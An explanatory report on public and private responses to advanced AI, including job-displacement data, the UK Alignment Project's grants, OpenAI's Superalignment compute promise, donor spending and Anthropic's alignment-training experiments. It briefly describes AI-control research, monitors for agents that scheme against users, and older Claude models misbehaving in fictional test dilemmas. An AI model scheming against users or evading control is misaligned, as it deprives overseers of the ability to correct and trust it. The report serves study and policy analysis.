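# Safety Research, Regulation and Worker Retraining as Responses to Advanced AI: What Has Been Tried and What It Achieved

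## The risks, the three responses and how to tell whether one works

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. They write text and software, answer technical questions and carry out long tasks with less and less supervision. Several laws identify them by the computing power used to train them. As these systems have improved, people who want a public response have mostly proposed paying for research that makes AI safer, regulating the companies that build it, or retraining the workers whose jobs it takes over. The US government has paid for retraining since the 1960s, whereas laws written for frontier AI date from the 2020s.

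### Two dangers

Catastrophic risk is the danger that an AI system causes mass death, very large damage or a loss of human control. Someone might use a system to make a weapon or break into a power grid, or the system might pursue a goal that its developers never intended. Lawmakers set different thresholds for how much harm counts as catastrophic, but no AI system has yet caused harm on anything like that scale. For example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, was far smaller.

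Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the chance to be hired, because a machine or program now does the work. It can happen without a malfunction or a bad actor. An AI system that does what its owner wants may displace more people than a faulty one, because employers will trust it with more of the work.

Safety research and regulation mainly address catastrophic risk. Safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, testing them for dangerous abilities and detecting when they misbehave. Alignment is the part of this research that studies how to make a system follow human intent and stay under human oversight. Regulation of frontier AI puts legal duties on developers, such as publishing a plan for limiting catastrophic risk. Retraining addresses job displacement by teaching adults the skills for a different job, usually in courses of weeks to two years. Success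 against one of these risks does little to reduce the other.

### Why the market may not do enough by itself

Economists usually justify public spending or regulation by pointing to something that buyers and sellers will get wrong if left alone. The case for each of the three responses rests on a different failure.

Safety research is much like a public good. If one company spends $50 million developing a method for catching AI systems that deceive their users, then publishes it, every rival and government can use it for free. The public gains a great deal, but the company gets only its own share of that gain, and it has used time and staff that its rivals put into better products. It will therefore spend less on safety research than the public would want. It can keep the method secret, but then other companies' systems stay as dangerous as before.

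The main economic argument for rules that apply before anything goes wrong is that much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company responsible. If a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm to society is $1 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. A precaution that costs $100 million and removes the danger would therefore benefit society but lose money for the shareholders. Making the company liable for damage narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because a bankrupt company cannot pay.

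Retraining is hard to finance. A worker who loses a job at 45 may need a year without wages to learn a new trade. Few banks will lend against the hope of higher pay later, because they cannot repossess a skill as they could a house. Employers also hesitate to pay for training, because workers can take general skills to a competitor.

These arguments give a government a reason to act, but they don't establish that any particular programme will help. Rachel Lipson makes this point about young workers in a paper that Work Shift, a news outlet on education and jobs, described in August 2026. Lipson is a former Biden administration adviser who now advises RAISE US, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to help workers adapt to AI. She asks policymakers to decide what has gone wrong. Young people may lack skills, or they may have the skills but fail to find the employers who want them. There may be too few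 entry-level jobs, or the wage may be too high for what a beginner can produce. Training directly addresses only the lack of skills, and Lipson warns that it cannot make up for a fall in entry-level hiring. She also notes that governments may pay for training that employers would have provided anyway.

### Jobs and AI in late 2026

The headline figures for the United States are good. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% in October, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, and the labour force shrank by 178,000, which makes the rate look better because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. However, the number of people who had stopped looking but told the survey they would like to work fell by 547,000. Layoffs are rare. In the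 last week of November, 181,000 people filed a first claim for unemployment benefit, the fewest since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday lowered the number somewhat, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

By comparison, companies blame few layoffs on AI. The bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). That total is only slightly more than the number of new benefit claims in one quiet week. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a separate count, attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, about a fifth of all the cuts that employers announced.

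Both counts depend on what employers choose to say. Challenger's monthly figure fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. Automation itself is unlikely to have moved like that. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and executives have their own reasons for naming one cause over another. The labour researcher Fabian Stephany described the logic as "We can use AI to make good excuses" in Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026). The counts can also be too low, because they leave out employers who stop filling vacancies without announcing it.

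That second channel may matter more. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment in the United States is about 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, whose purpose gives it an interest in the subject. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, and say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of it. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the trend used. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the growth of 2015 to 2019, a period with no recession, and estimated a gap of 3 million, though he also seems to have counted a broader set of industries.

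The most closely watched figure is for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the other three groups, employment in the most exposed groups therefore fell by about 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. (The 13% that press accounts often quote for 2025 came from a different method.) Older workers show no comparable gap, and there has been little effect on pay. The change has come through reduced hiring, with little sign of extra departures.

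Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of their evidence supports that explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, it remains when they leave out technology firms, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. Other evidence weakens it. The gap shrinks when they take workers' education into account, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys. The education result may mean that something else harmed graduate jobs, or that graduate jobs are the ones AI harms, and the researchers leave both readings open.

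Evidence from other countries suggests that AI has had small effects on employment so far. Journal du Net's *L'OCDE affirme que l'IA ne provoque pas de "baisse généralisée" de l'emploi* (2026) covers a 2026 report by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. The OECD found that young people's trouble finding work began before generative AI, though it thinks AI probably contributes. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes a later survey of more than 8,000 employers, in which 11% of the firms that use AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of the firms that don't. Only 9% of the AI-using firms that had cut staff called AI a major reason.

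The case for large-scale retraining rests more on forecasts than on present losses. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers over a decade and thinks a recession could speed this up. These workers would leave their current jobs, but many would find others.

### Why good outcomes prove little by themselves

A weakness of the OECD's comparison of 11% with 12% is that firms choose whether to use AI, and growing firms may adopt it sooner. If so, AI could be eliminating jobs in those firms while their growth hides the loss. The same self-selection problem affects nearly every claim that a training programme works.

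A training course's placement rate doesn't show how many jobs the course produced, because some trainees would have found work anyway. Suppose a city trains 100 unemployed people in IT support at $10,000 each, and 70 of them have jobs a year later. If 68 of 100 similar people who got no training also have jobs by then, the course produced two extra jobs. The city spent $1 million, which is about $14,300 per placement but $500,000 per extra job. (The course might also raise wages for the other 68, which would have to be measured separately.) The example is invented, but two percentage points is also the average gain that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in its own review of 56 randomised studies of job training, according to Work Shift.

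Comparing people who took a course with people who didn't is reliable only if the two groups were similar to begin with. People who sign up tend to be more motivated than those who don't, and may have more savings or better health. Programme staff often screen applicants too, and pick those most likely to succeed. The first problem is called self-selection and the second selection, and both make a programme look better than it is. Timing can have the same effect. People often enrol just after losing a job, when their earnings are at their lowest, so a comparison of earnings before and after the course will show a recovery that would have happened anyway.

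In a randomised trial, the organisers deal with this by recruiting more eligible applicants than they have places for and offering the places by lottery. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then have similar motivation, health and luck, so researchers can credit later differences to the programme.

Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 people in each group, random variation alone would often produce a gap of six or seven points, so the city's two-point gain could easily be due to chance. A trial would need roughly 8,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 68% to 70% at the usual standard of statistical significance. Many training trials are much smaller, and a "no significant effect" result from one of them may only mean that the trial was too small to detect the effect.

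Some winners of the lottery never turn up. Suppose 1,000 people receive an offer and 600 take it. Careful researchers compare all 1,000 with the people who received no offer, because the 400 who stayed away differ from the rest and leaving them out would bring back self-selection. The result is the effect per person offered. If it is two points, and the offer did nothing for the 400, the average gain per participant was 2 divided by 0.6, or about 3.3 points. Both numbers are legitimate, but a reader who compares one programme's effect per participant with another's effect per person offered may rank the programmes wrongly.

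Even a good trial of retraining can mislead. People who lose the lottery for places may find a similar course elsewhere, and the trial then measures only the difference between two kinds of training. A graduate may also get a job that another applicant would otherwise have had, so the trial shows a gain although total employment is unchanged. This displacement matters little for a programme with 500 places but is a serious problem for a national scheme in a slump.

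### The four questions

Four questions can be put to every attempt, whichever danger it addresses:

1. Who tried it? A company that reports on its own safety work, or a charity that reports on its own graduates, has an interest in the answer.
2. At what scale? A programme that works for 300 carefully chosen people may fail for 300,000, and a grant fund of $10 million will not change an industry that spends hundreds of billions.
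3. What did anyone measure? Earnings after five years are worth more than job placements after three months.
4. Against what comparison? A lottery is best. Failing that, researchers may use similar people, places or companies that the programme did not reach.

The fourth question is by far the hardest to answer for safety research and regulation. A researcher can make a valid comparison by testing the same model with and without a safety technique, but it covers only one technique on one model. Nobody can randomly choose which AI developers a law applies to. A regulator can compare developers above and below a legal threshold, but those companies differ in many other ways.

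The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that a response works. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the probability of ten years without one is about 90%. If a law halves the risk, that probability rises to about 95%, so an observer learns almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether the law worked. Judgements have to rest on smaller events that happen more often, such as security incidents or models misbehaving in tests, and on an argument that their frequency rises and falls with the risk of catastrophe.

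The third question also requires distinguishing evidence of activity from evidence of results. Grants awarded, papers published, safety plans filed and students enrolled are activity. Results are less harm, models that misbehave less often, or higher earnings than people would otherwise have had. Activity is easier to count and can be measured sooner, so most official accounts of new programmes mostly report activity. These measures can also be ambiguous. If developers report twice as many incidents in a law's second year, AI may have become more dangerous or companies may have become more honest, and readers cannot tell which from the count alone.

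## Public grants for safety research: the UK's Alignment Project

Companies have a weak incentive to develop safety methods that their rivals can copy for free, so a government that wants more of this research may have to pay for it. The British government has tried this with the Alignment Project, a fund that has awarded about £27 million ($36 million) to 60 research projects in eight countries. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is one of the donors, wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the fund is one of the largest devoted to independent alignment research.

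### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which leads the fund, is a research body within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and works on ways to limit them. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

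The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million ($88 million), according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and in October his government announced a further £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The chancellor confirmed the sum in the Budget, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. The Treasury said the money was for testing new systems, research and technical standards, so it is unclear how much, if any, will reach outside researchers. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. He wants it to publish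 details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of the largest economies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The institute had run two smaller grant schemes before this one. It planned the first in 2024 with UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, and expected to make about 20 exploratory grants, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*. The grants went to projects on how AI might disrupt wider systems such as power grids and financial markets. The second, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 and offered up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

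The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute asked for research on how to stop AI systems from doing something dangerous even when they try to, which researchers call control, and on how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

Applicants had six weeks to send a short proposal. More than 800 proposals arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and invited 101 applicants to write a full proposal. Each applicant then spent up to four weeks improving the plan and budget with a research sponsor, an expert the institute assigned. A separate panel assessed the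 full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. The sponsors did not sit on the panel because the institute did not want people to judge plans they had helped to write (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

About one in 13 applicants won a grant, as did about three in five of those shortlisted. If the 60 projects receive the whole £27 million, the average grant is £450,000 ($600,000).

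The grants cover all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries. Training is not eligible because the institute expects teams to have the skills already. The fund therefore pays established mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to work on alignment, and does less to produce new researchers, although a grant can pay a PhD student for the length of a project. Winners may also get cloud computing time and credits for using commercial AI models, which is useful because university departments can rarely afford experiments on large models. Companies could also apply, but they might receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the business.

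The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. It recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months.

### Who pays and who chooses

Fifteen organisations support the fund alongside the institute. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, were among the first, along with public bodies and charities. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and three others joined in February 2026, when the total rose from £15 million to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the new money. At the average grant size, that would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. The institute gave no figure for any other company when it announced the awards.

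Companies that develop advanced AI are paying for research that may show their products are unsafe. OpenAI says its grant does not influence selection and only lets the institute fund more projects that have already passed expert review. The timing supports this, because the gift became public on the day of the awards, long after the institute had drawn up its shortlist.

The position of the earlier donors is less clear. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could "review and score applications according to their own criteria", and the final decisions took these reviews into account. Anthropic was already a funder when the institute wrote those rules. Donors have ordinary reasons to look at what they are paying for, and the rule does not show that any company steered a grant. But because the rules let donors take part, their separation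 from grant decisions depended on how they behaved.

The advisers also have ties to the donors and winners. The fund's expert advisers guide its research direction, according to the AI Security Institute. One of them, Zico Kolter, was on OpenAI's board when the fund opened, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Another, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant. Schmidt Sciences, a charity and one of the donors, has separately funded both men's research. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and the advisers' published role does not include picking winners. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but "independent" here means only independent of a company's management and product plans.

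Restrictions on publishing could also limit the research's independence. The case for public funding depends on everyone being able to use the results, but the institute told applicants that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on who was paying. It expected projects with venture capital to raise the most questions about commercial secrecy.

### What the researchers are asking

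Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to find. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in a million conversations. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a product that handles a billion conversations will do it about 1,000 times. The tester cannot tell this model from one that is ten times safer. Jiang will estimate such rates with standard statistical tools for rare events, which people who evaluate language models seldom use, according to Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

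The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying whether developers and governments could use mechanism design to govern AI systems whose aims they cannot observe directly. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people will behave well. An auction, for instance, can be designed so that bidders gain nothing by lying about what they would pay. Bergemann and Morris are especially interested in memory, because a developer can erase what an AI system remembers, which an employer cannot do with a worker. The developer could, for example, repeat a test without the system learning to recognise it.

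LawZero's project, Scientist AI, explores whether a system can be very capable at explaining the world without becoming an agent with goals of its own. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to act on its own goals. The system also tracks the sources of its information, which should help it separate facts from opinions that people have posted online.

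Some of the other projects study even more basic questions. Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford is building a mathematical model of how training could produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has already gone wrong, or whether developers need stronger safeguards.

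### Results so far

The first papers came out in September 2026, seven months after the awards. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training on huge amounts of text and the final training that turns it into an assistant. In alignment midtraining, developers use that stage to train the model on documents about how an AI should behave. A second paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), has almost the same title as Bergemann and Morris's project and probably came out of it.

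The institute also supports research by providing computing power. Geodesic Research, a small non-profit group, wrote in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) that its work was possible only because the institute had given it access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. This is stronger evidence of an effect than an ordinary acknowledgement, because Geodesic described what would have happened without the support, although grantees have good reason to be generous to their supporters.

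These papers show that research is taking place. The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of the fund, and it is too early for one to reveal much about the results. Each team must submit a final report, which the fund's own staff check to see whether the team has delivered what it promised. This protects taxpayers from paying for work that nobody did, but a team could deliver everything it promised without affecting how anyone builds AI.

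A proper evaluation would have to establish what the researchers would have done without the money. The best available comparison is with the 41 shortlisted proposals that the board turned down. An evaluator could follow the funded and rejected applicants for several years and record how many of the rejected applicants did the work with other funds, how many in each group were still working on alignment, and how many produced a method that an AI developer adopted.

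The comparison would be rough, because the board presumably rejected the weaker proposals. Comparing only the proposals that narrowly won or narrowly lost would help, but would leave very few. Even with all 101 proposals, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 30 percentage points, such as developers adopting methods from 58% of the funded projects and 30% of the others. The institute could learn more in a future round by holding a lottery among proposals that its panel rated about equally.

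Adoption does not prove that a method works either. Proving that would require comparing the same model with and without the method, on tests that its inventors did not write. The evaluator should also measure whether the method makes the model more capable, for reasons discussed below. Theoretical projects such as Van Roy's may take years to produce anything that can be tested this way.

In November 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Their assessment covered the whole field and was not a judgment of the grants, which were nine months old, but it does mean that the problem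 the fund exists to solve remains open.

### Other public funds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that also supports the Alignment Project, announced a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million ($79 million), more than twice the Alignment Project's total. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it funds teams in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, and in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A proof offers more certainty than any number of tests, but only about properties that someone has specified precisely. If the harms that matter can't be specified this way, much of the programme's money will have gone into one failed idea, whereas the Alignment Project has spread a smaller sum across 60 ideas.

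Canada supports the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research charity that receives money from the Canadian, Alberta and Québec governments. CIFAR chose four projects, including Jiang's and Kong's, and gives each 165,000 Canadian dollars for one year, with a possible second. That is enough for a professor to hire one or two junior researchers. Brooks reported that the four brought CIFAR's AI safety programme to 16 projects.

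### Is it a good use of public money?

The main argument for public grants is that outside researchers can study questions that companies have little reason to pursue. A company will pay for methods that fit the models it sells now, but has less reason to pay for a theory that may be useful in ten years, or only if today's way of building AI proves to be a dead end. OpenAI itself makes this argument, and adds that in many areas companies have no advantage over outsiders.

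The usual reply is that the most important experiments need the newest models and a lot of computing power, which companies control. OpenAI also makes this point, and the fund partly concedes it by offering computing time and credits. Outsiders' advantage is clearest in theory, statistics and economics, where the fund has made many of its grants. It is much weaker in studying how the latest unreleased model behaves.

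The whole fund would pay for a tiny fraction of the computing that AI companies buy in a year. But theoretical work needs little money, and the field had little before. Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer, so the fund's initial £15 million was larger. (Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.) The institute had enough good proposals left on its shortlist to spend another £12 million. This is better evidence of unmet need than the number of applications, since the institute turned down seven in eight at the first stage.

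**Grants are slow.** The institute planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025, but the government announced the winners three months later. The first papers appeared almost 14 months after the launch, by which time developers had released several generations of models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said at the launch that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". The delay matters less for theorems and statistical methods, such as Jiang's work and Bergemann and Morris's, because they do not go out of date when a new model appears. Experiments on particular models are much more likely to.

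The gap between rounds is harder to defend. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer (DSIT, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The AI Security Institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher deciding whether to leave another field for alignment needs to know there will be money after the first year or two.

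**Safety research may speed up AI.** The clearest example among the 60 projects is Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's work at Stanford on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. They want to make the outcome of training more predictable, so that developers can steer it towards safer models. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which would interest any AI company, whether or not it cares about safety. None of the institute's five selection criteria covers this possible effect. The government has promoted the fund partly by saying that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption".

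One reply is that a few hundred thousand pounds cannot noticeably accelerate an industry that already spends billions on faster training. But then the same sum could affect safety only if safety research is so neglected that each extra pound achieves much more there. That is plausible for Jiang's rare failures, which few people are studying, but doubtful for optimisers, which many companies are already trying to improve.

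## Safety research paid for by AI companies and donors

The Alignment Project's $36 million is a small part of current spending on AI safety. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, and wealthy donors pay for work outside the companies. The donors' plans for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, roughly 50 times the size of the British fund.

### Research inside the companies

A safety researcher at an AI company has access to unreleased models and computing power that outsiders lack. If a method works, colleagues can build it into the next product. But the company also decides which questions she studies, how much computing power she gets and what she may publish.

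There is no reliable total for what companies spend on this work. In the newspaper opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate from staffing and concluded that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Job titles are a poor guide, though, because an engineer who teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests may work on a product team.

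### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known public commitment by a company to a fixed safety budget. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

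Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people who knew the team's work, it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders gave it far less in their quarterly computing budgets and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still published research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one person told Kahn that the shortage had stopped its more ambitious projects.

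Most of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff forced the board to bring Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other jobs.

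Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team's share of compute was around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise was so vague that even that figure does not prove on its own that OpenAI broke it. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and meant to give the team 20 of them over four years, or five a year. If the company's total had grown to 300 units by July 2024, five units would have been 1.7% of it. On another reading, the team should have had 20 units every year. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained which reading was right, or ruled out leaving most of the computing power until the fourth year. The stronger evidence is that leaders kept turning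 down the team's requests, then closed the team with more than three years of the promise left. OpenAI could have moved the same computing power to safety work elsewhere in the company, but an outsider could not have known.

Outsiders could have checked a promise that specified an amount in chip-hours, a schedule for each year and someone outside the company with access to the records. Gifts to other organisations are easier to check. For instance, the British government could confirm that OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project had arrived.

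### The donors

The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its staff usually look for projects themselves, but they also issue open calls. In early 2025 they invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas and planned to spend about $40 million over five months.

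That call now looks modest. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. (Transformer's figure of $12 million for 2024 is so much lower because it covered only alignment and oversight projects. Any total for "AI safety" depends heavily on what the person counting includes.)

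Much of the growth comes from a few very large grants. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years.

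Coefficient has also made its decisions much faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it, though this means fewer people check each decision. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, staff approved $10 million to help him start a safety institute, whereas the Alignment Project took more than six months from launch to awards.

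Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023 with several charities and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Together they put in more than $10 million. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, named 11 recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They were chosen from more than 100 proposals and shared over $5 million. Among them, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

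The organisation that ran the fund closed in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum took over and said the remaining money would go to narrow, urgent projects. The fund has named no new recipients in 2026 and appears to be winding down, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to donors from a non-profit funding platform.

### How much money and how many people

The bulletin is also the best recent source for the total. Manifund lists what each large donor gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026, using grant databases, job advertisements and private conversations. Adding up its figures, in millions of dollars, gives:

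| Donor | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
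| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The 2026 column combines grants with amounts that funders hoped to give. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants to make society more resilient to AI. By November it had not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Without the OpenAI Foundation, and with Longview held at its 2025 level, the total is about $1.5 billion, still more than two and a half times the 2025 figure.

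Other errors are harder to estimate. The table counts some money twice, because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, which makes its own grants. It may also count a three-year grant entirely in the year it was signed. It includes policy work, training courses and events, so the sum for laboratory research is lower. But it leaves out governments and everything the companies spend on their own staff.

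The number of people working on AI safety is even less certain. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on other safety work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These totals add up staff estimates for each safety organisation the author knew of, so they miss others, several of which readers pointed out. They also predate most of the 2026 funding.

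### Set against spending on AI itself

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending (buildings, chips and other long-lasting assets) in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Alphabet, which owns Google, plans up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a combined total of up to about $740 billion.

Donors plan to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in a year, or $1 for every $400 of the $740 billion that these companies are putting into buildings and equipment. The AI Safety Fund began with $10 million, an amount that two of its sponsors, Alphabet and Microsoft, together spend on buildings and equipment about every 15 minutes.

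The same four companies' capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, or $725 for every $1 of donations. The following year, capital spending rose by about 80% while donations more than tripled, so spending fell relative to donations.

This comparison exaggerates the imbalance in two ways. Some of the $740 billion pays for Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and the safety total leaves out research inside the companies. If the companies employ 300 safety researchers and spend $3 million a year on each in pay and computing power, that would add $0.9 billion and change the ratio to about 1 in 270. The ratio would reach 1 in 100 only if the companies spent more than $5.5 billion on safety. The 1 in 270 estimate falls within the very rough range of $100 to $1,000 of AI spending per dollar of safety spending in Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on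 safety* (2025).

No one knows what the right ratio would be. The size of the chip budget matters most to researchers who want to retrain a large model many times to see which version behaves best.

### What the money has bought

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic ran on older Claude models. The researchers tested the models with fictional dilemmas that gave them a chance to misbehave. Training a model on similar dilemmas raised its score on this test, but it did no better in separate audits of its behaviour, so it had learned little beyond how to handle that kind of story.

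The researchers then tried training that looked nothing like the test. They taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, where the person had to make the hard choice and the model only helped them think about it. This training reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour to about zero when it later faced fictional dilemmas of its own. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

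The comparison is fair because it is between copies of one model trained in different ways. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the near-zero result comes from one set of invented situations. A model can do well in those situations and still behave badly during a long task for a real customer.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside a model, so it has some interest in pointing out the limits of training. But Anthropic gains little by publicising those limits, which makes the statement more believable. It is also compatible with the May result, because Kutasov and colleagues found a kind of training that carried over unusually well, while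 Lindsey was describing what usually happens.

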